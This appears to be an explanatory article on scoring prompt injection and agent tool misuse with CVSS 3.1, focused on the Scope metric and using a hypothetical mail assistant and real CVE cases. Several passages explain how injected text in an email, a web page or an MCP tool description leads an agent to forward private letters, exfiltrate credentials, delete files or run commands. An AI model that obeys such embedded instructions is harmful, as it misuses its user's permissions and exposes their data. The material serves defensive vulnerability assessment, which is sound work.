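# Scoring prompt injection and agent tool misuse with CVSS: when an effect on other users or systems raises severity

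## CVSS scores, prompt injection and agents: the background

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard for rating the severity of flaws in software, hardware and firmware from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns the standard and licenses it for free. A scorer picks values for a fixed set of metrics, and a formula calculates the score from them. Versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both in use. Version 3.1 dates from 2019, some years before companies began connecting language models to mail programs and code editors, but companies now use it to score prompt injection flaws, in which a model follows instructions in text that it should only have read. When the model can also send mail or run commands, the harm often affects users or systems other than the one that received the text, and scorers disagree about how much this should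 affect the score.

### What a base score is for

The CVSS score people quote is nearly always the base score. Base metrics cover what stays the same over time and across installations, and they assume a reasonable worst case. Version 3.1 also has Temporal metrics for things that change, such as whether usable attack code is in circulation, and Environmental metrics, which let customers adjust the score to their own networks. Vendors typically publish only the base metrics and leave the rest to their customers.

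A base score therefore measures severity, not risk. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* explains that FIRST stressed this point in version 3.1 because of concerns that people were relying on the base score where they needed a fuller assessment. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page also states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." A flaw that scores 9.8 in a program on one disconnected laptop may never hurt anyone, while one that scores 6.5 can be urgent if criminals are exploiting it this week.

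Organisations nevertheless base requirements on the score. Under NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), the requirements for a British government-backed security certificate, an organisation has 14 days to install an update if it fixes a flaw that has a v3 base score of 7 or above or that the vendor calls critical or high risk. The payment card industry adopted CVSS in 2007, and according to FIRST, merchants who process cards had to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more.

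A flaw's score can also affect the reward for reporting it. On HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outside researchers to report flaws, severity helps set the range of the reward, according to HackerOne's *Severity*. But GitHub, a code-hosting company, explains in *How is the bounty reward determined?* that its engineers use their own severity guidelines instead of CVSS ratings.

The US government has lately moved away from CVSS scores. In June, CISA (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency, announced a directive that ranks patches by how exposed a system is, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, the directive ends federal agencies' duty to prioritise by CVSS. Its deadlines apply in every case from about 7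 December 2026. Abdullahi (2026) similarly argued in the trade press article *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that security teams need to know about exploitation, exposure and business impact before they decide what to patch. News reports of a flaw still tend to include its score, if only because readers take in "9.3, Critical" faster than a description of the bug.

### The eight base metrics

FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector string as well, a line of abbreviations that lists the value chosen for each metric. For example, AV:N means that Attack Vector is Network, and S:C means that Scope is Changed. The table lists the metrics in the order they appear in the string, and its last column gives the values in one example vector.

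| Metric | What the scorer decides | Possible values and their weights | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 | Network |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 | Low |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (Low 0.68 and High 0.5 if Scope is Changed) | None |
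| User Interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 | None |
| Scope (S) | Whether harm passes from one security authority to another | Unchanged, Changed (no weight; the choice selects the formula) | Changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much restricted information gets out | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | High |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | Low |
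| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can deny service | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | None |

The first four weights measure how easy the attack is. Multiplying them together and by a constant, 8.22, gives 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The last three measure the damage and combine as 1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22)(1 − 0), or about 0.657. A final step, which depends on Scope, combines the two figures and rounds up to one decimal place, giving 9.3 here.

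Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical. These bands are less precise than they look. The working group behind CVSS first sorted real flaws into severity levels by judgement. It then worked with the accountancy firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores roughly matched those levels, accepting errors of up to 0.5. According to FIRST, a combination of values that the group expected to be High may score anything from 6.6 to 9.3. The example scores 9.3, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the group would have considered it Critical.

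For the impact metrics, the scorer should go no further than a reasonable final outcome that the attacker can confidently reach, and should count only what the attacker gains through the flaw. If the attacker could already read a file and the flaw also lets them change it, the scorer should count the effect on Integrity but not Confidentiality.

### Who sets the score

Each publicly catalogued flaw has a record with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), often the company that makes the product, issues the record.

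Scoring usually starts before the CVE record exists. The finder reports the flaw and may propose a severity. On HackerOne, the researcher either picks a level by judgement or fills in a CVSS calculator. The vendor then decides the severity for itself. At GitLab, a software development platform that is also a CNA, staff validate each report and calculate the score themselves, according to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*. The CNA publishes the result.

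This arrangement lets many vendors score flaws in their own products. For years NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), also scored every submitted CVE, including those that a CNA had already scored. It ended that practice on 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026). Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and staff could not keep up, although they processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year. NIST no longer routinely adds a score where the CNA has given one, but anyone may ask it to. When a vendor withholds details, NVD policy is to assume the worst, so a flaw published with no details gets 10.0.

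CISA plays a smaller part. According to its *Unlocking Vulnrichment*, CISA adds a CVSS score when the CNA left one out and there is enough information to assign one, along with its own assessments of exploitation, automation and technical impact. If the CNA later supplies a score, CISA withdraws its own, and a CVE Program notice tells readers to prefer the CNA's data when both appear. Older records may therefore carry two conflicting scores, while a record from late 2026 will more often carry only the CNA's. A researcher who disagrees with that score has to dispute it with the CNA or petition NIST.

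### An assistant that reads and sends mail

A hypothetical assistant at a small accountancy firm consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The program sends the model a prompt, which is one long text containing the developer's instructions, then a request from an employee named Mara, then any material needed for the request. The model replies with text. Some replies are calls to tools, which are functions the program runs for the model, and these calls make the assistant an agent rather than just a chatbot. One tool reads Mara's mailbox, and another sends mail from her account.

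The assistant also uses retrieval. When Mara asks about a client, the program searches the firm's stored documents and pastes the closest matches into the prompt. Other tools may come from outside through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets a separate program, called an MCP server, offer tools and data to any assistant that supports it. The firm might get its calendar tool from an MCP server that another company runs.

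In a direct prompt injection, the user types something that gets the model to disregard the developer's instructions. This may give the user little access they didn't already have.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content the assistant may read, without interacting with the assistant directly. Suppose a stranger emails Mara an ordinary-looking invoice containing an instruction for the assistant to forward her recent letters from a client to an outside address. When Mara later asks for a summary of her new mail, the assistant's program fetches the messages and adds them to the model's prompt, where nothing reliably separates the stranger's instruction from Mara's request. The model follows the instruction and calls the tool that sends mail. The program runs the tool with Mara's permissions, and the mail server accepts the message because Mara is allowed to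 send mail. The attack requires no stolen password, and every access check works correctly.

Most of the example vector fits this case. The attacker works over the network and needs no account at the firm. Confidentiality is High if the letters are sensitive enough, Integrity is Low for one message sent in Mara's name, and Availability is None because everything keeps running. User Interaction is less obvious. Mara innocently took part by asking for a summary, and changing the value from None to Required lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.2, which is High. None would be right if the firm had set the assistant to process mail as it arrived.

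Language models make Attack Complexity hard to score because a model may follow an injected instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. FIRST reserves Low for attacks in which the attacker "can expect repeatable success". High covers attacks that take measurable effort against conditions outside the attacker's control, and it would lower the original 9.3 to 7.5. But an attacker who can send fifty invoices for free hardly needs each one to work. Low therefore seems the better reading for a model that follows the instruction fairly often, though the v3.1 text does not specify how often is enough.

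Even Attack Vector can be hard to score. FIRST says to score it as Local when the flaw is in a program that merely opens a malicious document, however the document arrived. That rule might cover a coding assistant that runs on a laptop and reads a poisoned file, but it is a poor fit for an assistant whose job is to take in messages from the network.

### CWE-1427 and the question of the boundary

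CVE numbers identify individual flaws, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues the kinds of mistake behind them. Prompt injection has its own class, CWE-1427. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page of a public vulnerability database, defines it as a product building prompts from external data in such a way that the model fails to tell the user's input from the developer's directives. In October 2026 the page listed 19 CVE records. Abdullahi put the year's total of new CVEs above 100,000 by mid-November, so the class is tiny, though 19 is probably an undercount because a CNA (an organization that assigns CVE numbers) can also file a prompt injection under an older class such as command injection.

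One of the 19 concerns Context7, a service that supplies programming documentation to coding agents through an MCP server. Eli Ainhorn of Noma Security found that an attacker could plant text in the service's field for custom instructions. When a developer's agent made a routine request for documentation, the text could lead the agent to send credentials from the developer's files to the attacker and to delete files. The text entered through Context7's service, but the damage occurred on the developer's machine.

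In MoviePilot, an open-source media application, the attacker's text could be on a web page or in a torrent's description. The application's agent would read it and then run the attacker's commands on the host computer. The third case comes from GitLab, which was both the vendor and the CNA. Its employee Mert Coskuner found that one user could insert content into an agent's instructions and trigger commands that the system attributed to other users. CISA added its judgements on exploitation, automation and impact, but did not add a score of its own.

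In all of these, the text enters at one place and the harm appears at another. CVSS 3.1 uses a single metric, Scope, to record whether the harm crosses a security boundary. Scope is Changed when the harmed component is under a different security authority (roughly, a different mechanism for deciding who may use what) from the component that contains the flaw. Version 4.0 drops Scope and scores harm to other systems separately. Under 3.1, harm that appears elsewhere is not enough by itself to make Scope Changed. Mara's letters sit on a mail server with its own access rules, which is a reason to choose Changed. But the assistant already had her permission to read those letters and to send mail, so a scorer can fairly reply that it stayed within the access it had been given.

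Some published scores mark Scope as Changed and others as Unchanged. VulnCheck, the security company that issued the MoviePilot record, marked it Unchanged and scored the flaw 8.8, although a stranger's web page could cause commands to run on the host. GitLab's record, as shown by GCVE, also has Scope as Unchanged, with a score of 7.3, although the commands ran under other people's names. For EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email extract data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, Microsoft marked Scope as Changed and published a score of 9.3, while NVD marked it Unchanged and gave the flaw 7.5.

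## What counts as a Scope change and how much it adds

In version 3.1, Scope depends on which security authority governs each component. FIRST defines a security authority as any mechanism that sets and enforces access rules, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code). Everything under one authority belongs to the same security scope. The metric is Changed if harm reaches another security scope, and Unchanged otherwise.

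To apply the definition, a scorer has to identify the vulnerable component, which contains the flaw, and the impacted component, which suffers the harm. FIRST's glossary adds that the vulnerable component is the one "that would be patched". The scorer then asks which authority governs each component. Two programs under the same operating system's access rules may well share a scope, so harm in a different program isn't enough to show a Scope change.

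If a component works solely for another one, FIRST counts it as part of the other's scope, even if it has its own access controls. For example, a database with its own users and permissions still belongs to an application's scope if it serves only that application. If several applications share the database, this rule doesn't apply, and the scorer has to decide whether the database is a separate authority.

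Some scorers still use older wording. *Scope*, a definition published by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes the metric as a flaw's ability to affect resources "beyond its means, or privileges". A program that misuses permissions it legitimately holds never exceeds its privileges, so this wording points to Unchanged. Under the CVSS 3.1 definition, the Scope value depends instead on which authority governs the harmed resource.

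### FIRST's examples

Arguments about Scope often depend on eleven short examples in FIRST's user guide. A companion document, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1* (2019), explains the scores of 29 real cases.

The clearest example is an escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one. The virtual machine and its host each control access to their own resources, so a flaw that lets someone inside the virtual machine read or delete the host's files changes Scope. FIRST scored a VMware flaw of this kind at 9.9; it could let a customer with one virtual machine run code on the host. More generally, breaking out of an enclosure built for security is a Scope change. FIRST notes that the flaw is then usually in the component that enforces the boundary, since a working boundary would have contained a flaw anywhere else.

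Cross-site scripting is more contentious. An attacker gets a website to deliver a malicious script that runs in another visitor's browser. FIRST treats this as a Scope change because the flaw is in the website and the harm is in the browser. By that reasoning, harm to a program that merely receives the vulnerable component's output could count as a Scope change.

Not everyone accepts this. Intigriti, which runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, counts a Scope change only if it gives the attacker a higher level of authorisation. Moving from a web application to the server's file system qualifies, but moving to the browser doesn't. A maintainer of XWiki, an open-source wiki program, argued in the forum thread *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories* that browsers keep websites apart. The script can therefore only touch what already belongs to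 the vulnerable site, unless it also exploits a flaw in the browser.

That technical objection is reasonable, but FIRST's example is explicit, and a scorer who claims to follow the standard should mark cross-site scripting as Changed. The choice often has a modest effect on the score. FIRST gave 6.1 to a flaw in a WordPress mail plugin that let a script read and alter some of a visitor's data, and the same flaw would score 5.4 with Scope Unchanged.

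In cross-site request forgery, the attacker tricks a victim's browser into sending a request to a site where the victim is logged in, and the site carries it out with the victim's permissions. FIRST gave such a flaw in SearchBlox, a search product, a score of 8.8. It rated Scope as Unchanged because the attacker's actions affected only SearchBlox. So using someone else's permissions does not by itself change Scope, which is relevant to an AI assistant that acts with its user's permissions.

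In SQL injection, text that an attacker submits becomes part of a database command. FIRST usually scores Scope as Unchanged here because it assumes the web application and the database share credentials. A back-end service that the application already controls is inside the application's scope, but other databases may be outside it. In one MySQL flaw, a server copied an attacker's text to remote servers, which then ran it as a command. FIRST scored Scope as Changed because the attacker logged in to one database server and the harm reached others.

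In FIRST's PDF reader example, a victim opens a malicious document, and the attacker can then compromise other files on the same computer. FIRST marks Scope as Unchanged because it assumes the PDF reader relies on the operating system's access controls and has none of its own. A program without its own access controls therefore shares the operating system's scope, however much damage the attacker does there. Shellshock, a flaw in a widely used command interpreter, could give an attacker complete control of a server, but FIRST still marked its Scope as Unchanged and scored it 9.8.

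Two flaws in Google's Chrome browser show how a sandbox affects whether Scope changes. In the first, a malicious image inside a PDF let an attacker take over the browser. FIRST marked Scope as Unchanged and scored the flaw 8.8. The second let an attacker escape Chrome's sandbox and write files to the operating system, so FIRST marked Scope as Changed and scored it 9.6. The two vectors are otherwise identical.

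Harm to people alone doesn't change Scope. If a flaw crashes a web server, its users lose the service, but FIRST marks Scope as Unchanged because "users are not considered components". To mark Scope as Changed, a scorer has to name another component that the flaw harms. A flaw in a router can qualify because the devices that depend on the router are components. If a backup keeps those devices running, the effect on them is negligible and Scope stays Unchanged.

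Two other examples in the user guide are the hardest to reconcile. In the first, an application gives users restricted access to resources it shares with other components, such as system files, and a flaw lets an attacker reach files that should be off limits. FIRST marks this Unchanged "since there is already a valid path across the trust boundary". In the second, a web application with its own authority lets users edit only the files in its installation folder, and a flaw exposes unrelated operating system files. FIRST marks this Changed.

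Both attackers get system files they shouldn't have. Scope is Unchanged if the application already gave its users a way to access that kind of resource and the attacker abused it. Scope changes if the application had its own authority and gave users no such access, but the attacker reached a resource outside that authority.

FIRST doesn't explain how specific the route has to be. Suppose an application lets users open files in a shared folder, but a flaw lets them open files anywhere on the disk. Someone who describes the route as "access to files" will choose Unchanged, while someone who describes it as "access to that folder" can argue for Changed. The same problem arises with an AI agent that has a mail or file tool.

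In XWiki, users with a special programming right can do anything on the host computer, and other users can't. An attacker who gains that power without the right is doing something XWiki allows only some users to do. Under version 3, the maintainer had marked Scope as Changed whenever the attacker could reach data outside XWiki on the server. FIRST's wording seems to favour Unchanged, because it refers to the features the application provides for users, not to what the attacker was allowed to do. But the examples are too brief to settle the matter.

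FIRST itself had to guess at Scope when it scored a flaw in an add-on for Joomla, a system for managing websites. The flaw let attackers read files elsewhere on the server. FIRST could not tell from public information whether Joomla's own access controls played any part, so it assumed they did and marked Scope as Changed, which gave the flaw a score of 5.8 instead of 5.3. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 CVSS users score common kinds of flaw. On every flaw for which the researchers analysed Scope, about 60% of users chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed.

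### The formulas

The score combines a measure of damage with a measure of how easy the attack is. The damage figure, which FIRST calls the Impact Sub-Score or ISS, has the same formula whatever the Scope:

ISS = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)

So does the measure of ease:

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

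Scope then affects the calculation in three places: the conversion of ISS into Impact, the weights for Privileges Required, and the final sum.

| Step | Scope Unchanged | Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 6.42 × ISS | 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵ |
| Weight for Privileges Required: Low | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Weight for Privileges Required: High | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| Base score | Impact + Exploitability | 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability) |

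The score is 0 if Impact is zero or less. Otherwise, the scorer caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1 while 4.00 stays at 4.0.

Some web copies of the formulas are missing digits, so it is worth checking the coefficients before using them. In one copy of Wixey's *Prioritizing patching*, an article from the security company Sophos, 6.42 and 7.52 appear as 42 and 52, although the worked example below them uses the correct 6.42. The exponent 15 can also lose its superscript and look like a multiplier.

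The vector for the accountancy firm's assistant works as an example. It describes a low-complexity network attack that needs no login or user action, with Scope Changed, Confidentiality High, Integrity Low and Availability None. As calculated earlier, its ISS is 0.6568 and its Exploitability is 3.887. The remaining steps depend on Scope:

1. Impact is 7.52 × 0.6278 − 3.25 × 0.6368¹⁵. The first part is 4.721 and the second only 0.004, which leaves 4.717.
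2. Adding Exploitability gives 8.604. Multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3.

With Scope Unchanged, Impact is 6.42 × 0.6568, or 4.217. Adding the Exploitability score of 3.887 gives 8.104, which rounds up to 8.2. Changing Scope therefore raises the unrounded score by 1.19, with about 0.50 coming from the larger Impact and 0.69 from the multiplier.

The next table repeats the calculation for other vectors. All are for network attacks of low complexity, and the figures in brackets are the scores before rounding up and capping at 10.

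| What the attack needs | Damage | Scope Unchanged | Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No login, no user action | One Low | 5.3 (5.299) | 5.8 (5.749) |
| No login, no user action | One High | 7.5 (7.482) | 8.6 (8.510) |
| No login, no user action | One High, one Low | 8.2 (8.104) | 9.3 (9.293) |
| No login, no user action | Three Highs | 9.8 (9.760) | 10.0 (10.730) |
| A user action | Three Highs | 8.8 (8.708) | 9.6 (9.594) |
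| An ordinary login | Three Highs | 8.8 (8.708) | 9.9 (9.890) |
| An ordinary login and a user action | Three Highs | 8.0 (7.941) | 9.0 (8.981) |
| An administrator's login | Three Highs | 7.2 (7.108) | 9.1 (9.001) |

A Scope change adds about one point to the score of many serious flaws. It adds only 0.2 to the worst flaws, which already score close to the cap, and as much as 1.9 when the attacker needs an administrator's login. Most of that 1.9 comes from the weight for Privileges Required, which nearly doubles from 0.27 to 0.5. A plausible reason is that an administrator of the vulnerable component may have few rights elsewhere. For instance, the administrator of a rented virtual machine has no rights over the host, so they still gain a lot by attacking it.

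A Scope change can also raise a score by changing which harm counts. With Scope Unchanged, the three impact metrics describe harm to the vulnerable component. With Scope Changed, FIRST tells the scorer to use the vulnerable or the impacted component, whichever suffers more. In a Juniper router flaw, an attacker on the same local network could corrupt the router's table of addresses and so intercept or cut off other customers' traffic. FIRST scored the flaw 9.3, based on the harm to those customers' devices. With Scope Unchanged, the partial damage to the router's own table would have scored 4.3.

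### What it takes to reach Critical

Critical starts at 9.0, so the score before rounding up has to be above 8.9. With Scope Unchanged, High ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability give the largest possible Impact, 5.873. Exploitability would then have to be above 3.027. Its maximum is 3.887, for a network attack of low complexity that needs no login and no user action.

Exploitability falls below the threshold if any one of these four conditions is harder for the attacker. It drops to 2.835 if the attack needs an ordinary login, a user action or a position on a neighbouring network, and to 2.221 if complexity is High. Even with three High impact ratings, those flaws score only 8.8 and 8.1 respectively.

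Without a Scope change, a Critical score (9.0 or higher) also requires severe damage. With Exploitability at 3.887, Impact must be above 5.013. One High and two Low impact ratings produce an Impact of 4.701 and a score of 8.6. Two Highs produce 5.177 and a score of 9.1.

With Scope Unchanged, a Critical flaw must allow a network attack of low complexity with no login and no user action, and must have at least two High impacts. Its score can only be 9.1 for two Highs, 9.4 for two Highs and a Low, or 9.8 for three Highs. Any other v3.1 base score in the Critical band, such as EchoLeak's 9.3, must come from a vector with Scope Changed.

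A finding that needs a login or a user's action can therefore be Critical only if Scope changed, so a dispute over that one metric can decide the rating. HiddenLayer, an AI security company that issues CVE records, marked one flaw that needed a user's action as Changed. According to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025), NVD marked it Unchanged and commented that it was "unclear if Scope change occurs". With NVD's value, the flaw could not be Critical however much damage it did.

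A Scope change alone doesn't make a finding Critical. The table shows the least damage needed for a Critical rating, again for a network attack of low complexity.

| What the attack needs | Least damage for Critical with Scope Changed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No login, no user action | One High, one Low | 9.3 |
| An ordinary login | One High, two Lows | 9.1 |
| A user action | Two Highs | 9.3 |
| An administrator's login | Two Highs, one Low | 9.0 |
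| An ordinary login and a user action | Three Highs | 9.0 |

The last row matches one of FIRST's examples. Cantemo Portal, a web application, let an ordinary user store a malicious script that ran when someone else opened the page containing it. The attack needs a login and a victim's action, yet FIRST scored it 9.0. With Scope Unchanged, it would have scored 8.0.

FIRST marks Scope as Changed because the script runs in the victim's browser. But the three Highs mostly describe harm to the server: if the victim is an administrator, the attacker can take over the portal and the operating system beneath it. This combination is allowed because the impact scores can reflect whichever component suffers more. A fairly small effect on another component, as long as it isn't negligible, can therefore cause severe damage to the vulnerable component itself to be scored with the higher formula. A scorer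 who marks a finding as Changed should state which other component the attack affects and how badly, because the vector string records neither.

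## Deciding where the security boundary lies in an AI system

Before choosing a Scope value for an AI system, a scorer has to decide which component is vulnerable and which authority governs it. FIRST's definitions and examples suggest a procedure of five steps:

1. Name the component that a fix would change. This is the vulnerable component.
2. Name the authority that grants this component its access.
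3. Name the resource that suffers the harm and the authority that governs it. If the authority is the same as in step 2, Scope is Unchanged.
4. If the authorities differ, ask whether the component already had a legitimate path to the resource, meaning a feature that gives its users access to it. If so, Scope is Unchanged. If not, it is Changed.
5. Write the answers beside the vector string.

None of the steps depends on how much damage the attack does, though severe damage can easily be mistaken for a Scope change. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight language models one of FIRST's examples, a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. FIRST marks Scope as Unchanged because Word and the files are under the same authority, but all eight models answered Changed. A newer model answered Unchanged, but it may have remembered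 the example.

### Which component would a fix change?

Suppose Mara's assistant gets its calendar tool from an MCP server. An attacker changes the tool description that the server sends to the assistant so that it includes an instruction to forward her client letters. The model follows the instruction, and the program around it sends the letters. A scorer could locate the vulnerability in the model, the program, the environment where the agent runs or the calendar server.

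Nobody can patch the model in the usual sense, although it seems the obvious place to locate the vulnerability because it followed the attacker's text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's NCSC, David C argues that models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. Training can only make attacks less likely to succeed.

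Naming the model as the vulnerable component may not affect Scope. When FIRST scored a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many programs include, it placed the library under the authority of the program that embeds it. A model inside an assistant is similar because it can reach Mara's mail only through the assistant. The comparison is weaker if another company hosts the model, because that company has its own access rules. A scorer who treated those rules as the relevant authority could mark almost any harm to a customer's mail as a Scope change, even though the hosting company never controlled access to the mail.

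The application around the model is usually the best place to draw the security boundary. Its developers can make it ask Mara before sending mail to a new address, or withhold the mail tool once the prompt contains outside text. *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), supports this choice because it attributes prompt injection to the application's design.

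The computer or sandbox where the agent runs is the vulnerable component only if it failed to contain something it should have contained. If the agent runs as an ordinary program on Mara's laptop, with no sandbox, no containment has failed, and the agent shares the operating system's scope, as a simple PDF reader does.

A tool server can work correctly and still deliver hostile text, as when it passes on a malicious calendar invitation that a stranger sent to Mara. In the example above, however, the attacker changed a description that only the server's operator should control, so the server needs a fix.

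The table shows how that attack scores when each component in turn is treated as the vulnerable one. The scores assume that the assistant acts automatically with Mara's permissions and that the damage is the same as in the earlier mail example (Confidentiality High, Integrity Low and Availability None).

| Vulnerable component | Authority that governs it | Existing path to the letters? | Scope and score |
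|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The application's, by analogy with OpenSSL | Yes | Unchanged, 8.2 |
| Application | The mail server, which accepts Mara's permissions | Yes | Unchanged, 8.2 |
| Sandbox that should have kept the agent away from mail | The sandbox's own rules | No | Changed, 9.3 |
| Calendar server that another company runs for many customers | The server's own access rules | No | Changed, 9.3 |
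| Calendar server that works only for this assistant | The assistant's | Yes | Unchanged, 8.2 |

The choice of component can move the same attack from High to Critical. A scorer shouldn't pick a component to get a preferred score, and asking what a fix would change makes this harder to do. If both the calendar server and the assistant need a fix, they have separate flaws. FIRST allows a combined score for flaws that an attacker uses together, but the scorer should also list each flaw with its own score.

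### The case for Changed

The attack lets a stranger who could previously only send Mara mail obtain her client letters. People who favour Changed can compare this with cross-site scripting. Like the vulnerable website, the assistant takes in a stranger's text and passes on something that another component trusts, here a request to the mail server.

Two of FIRST's scored cases support this reading. In one, a Cisco router failed to apply its filtering rules to certain traffic, which let outsiders reach devices the router should have protected. In the other, an attacker could plant false website addresses in a DNS server and send people who relied on it to the wrong sites. FIRST marked both as Changed because a flaw in one component harmed others that depended on it. The mail server also depends on the assistant, since it accepts any request made with Mara's permissions as hers.

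CERT/CC's older wording also helps somewhat. It defines Changed as harm to resources "beyond the authorization privileges intended by the vulnerable component." The assistant's developers intended Mara, not a stranger, to direct its access to her mail.

These comparisons have limits. The Cisco router was meant to block unwanted traffic, whereas the mail server, not the assistant, controls access to Mara's mailbox. Websites don't normally let users run scripts in one another's browsers, but Mara's assistant is supposed to read her mail and send messages. The argument is therefore more convincing when the assistant reaches something that none of its features should access.

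### The case for Unchanged

Under FIRST's definition, a security authority must enforce access rules, which a language model does not do. David C writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data inside a prompt. So when a model treats a stranger's text as an instruction, the text has not crossed from one security authority into another. The mail server does enforce access rules, but those rules worked correctly.

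The attacker misuses access that the application already had, as in SQL injection with shared credentials, which FIRST usually marks as Scope Unchanged. David C's warning against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is about defence and does not affect Scope. Developers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, but they have no equally reliable method for models.

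A better objection is that the database may be within the application's scope, while the firm's mail server is outside the assistant's because it serves every employee. The case for Unchanged then depends on the path in step 4. FIRST reasons similarly about an attacker who fills a disk that several programs share. The other programs may be affected, but Scope is Unchanged because the attacker is still using the application's ordinary capabilities.

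The Confidentiality impact is already High because a stranger obtained Mara's sensitive letters. Marking Scope as Changed for the same reason would count that access twice, raising the score again without identifying a boundary that failed.

Some published scores follow this approach. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) scores a prompt injection attack on a clinical AI system at 7.5 with Scope Unchanged. CIRCL lists a GitLab flaw that exposed a private issue (an entry in a project's task list) at 6.4, also with Scope Unchanged.

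It is still unclear whose path counts, because Mara was allowed to read her letters through the assistant but the stranger wasn't. In FIRST's example of an existing path, the attacker also reaches resources that should be off limits, so the attacker doesn't need permission for the path to count. But the example describes an application that gives its users restricted access, and FIRST may not have had complete outsiders in mind. Unchanged is the better-supported choice when an assistant uses only the access its user gave it, though FIRST's text leaves some room for disagreement.

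### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but the same directory held the company's billing information.

Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed the request, and the compiler destroyed the billing information. According to Hardy, this happened because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and couldn't keep them separate.

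David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Mara's assistant fits the description well enough, because a stranger who has no permission to read her mail can get the assistant to use her permission.

The idea of a confused deputy somewhat supports scoring Scope as Unchanged. Such a deputy already has permission to do what the attacker wants, so there is often an existing path to the resource. In Hardy's case, the same operating system governed the compiler and the billing file, so Scope would be Unchanged under CVSS 3.1.

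*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), from the researchers who found EchoLeak, likens the attacker's email to a program with few permissions that uses a "suid" program to reach protected resources. A suid program runs with its owner's permissions, whoever starts it. Ravia uses the comparison to explain the danger, but taken literally, it would also suggest Unchanged, because a suid program and the files it opens are normally under the same operating system.

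But calling Mara's assistant a confused deputy isn't enough to determine Scope. MITRE's *CWE-441*, the catalogue entry for confused deputies, lists three conditions. The product must have different access from whoever sends the request, the attacker must be unable to make the request directly, and the attacker must be able to create a request that the product wasn't meant to pass on. The assistant meets all three, but none of them concerns which authority governs the harmed resource. MITRE also notes that most attacks could be described this way, including SQL injection. FIRST has scored Scope for SQL injection as Unchanged in some cases and Changed in others.

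### Trust boundaries, LLM Scope Violations and CVSS Scope

A trust boundary separates parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, such as incoming mail and a firm's private records. Indirect prompt injection sends untrusted text across such a boundary. CVSS Scope depends on where the harm occurs, so crossing the boundary doesn't by itself change Scope.

FIRST's wording makes it easy to confuse crossing a trust boundary with a Scope change. FIRST says Scope changes when a flaw's impact "breaches a security/trust boundary", but the same sentence also requires harm to components outside the vulnerable component's security scope. A scorer who quotes only the first half could mark every indirect prompt injection as Changed.

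"LLM Scope Violation" is a separate term that comes from Aim Labs, the research group that found EchoLeak. Ravia defines it as an attack in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. The violation can happen within one prompt, because the context is the text the model is working with. The definition doesn't require a second component or a second security authority. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, adds to the confusion by explaining the term as a violation of the AI's trust boundary.

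Suppose a stranger's invoice makes Mara's assistant report the wrong amount in a summary. Untrusted text has crossed a trust boundary, but the model hasn't used any of Mara's private data, so this isn't an LLM Scope Violation. CVSS Scope is Unchanged because no other component was harmed.

If the invoice makes the assistant send out a client's letter, that is an LLM Scope Violation. CVSS Scope could still be either Changed or Unchanged, depending on who governs the letter and whether the assistant could already reach it.

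### Two permission designs for Mara's assistant

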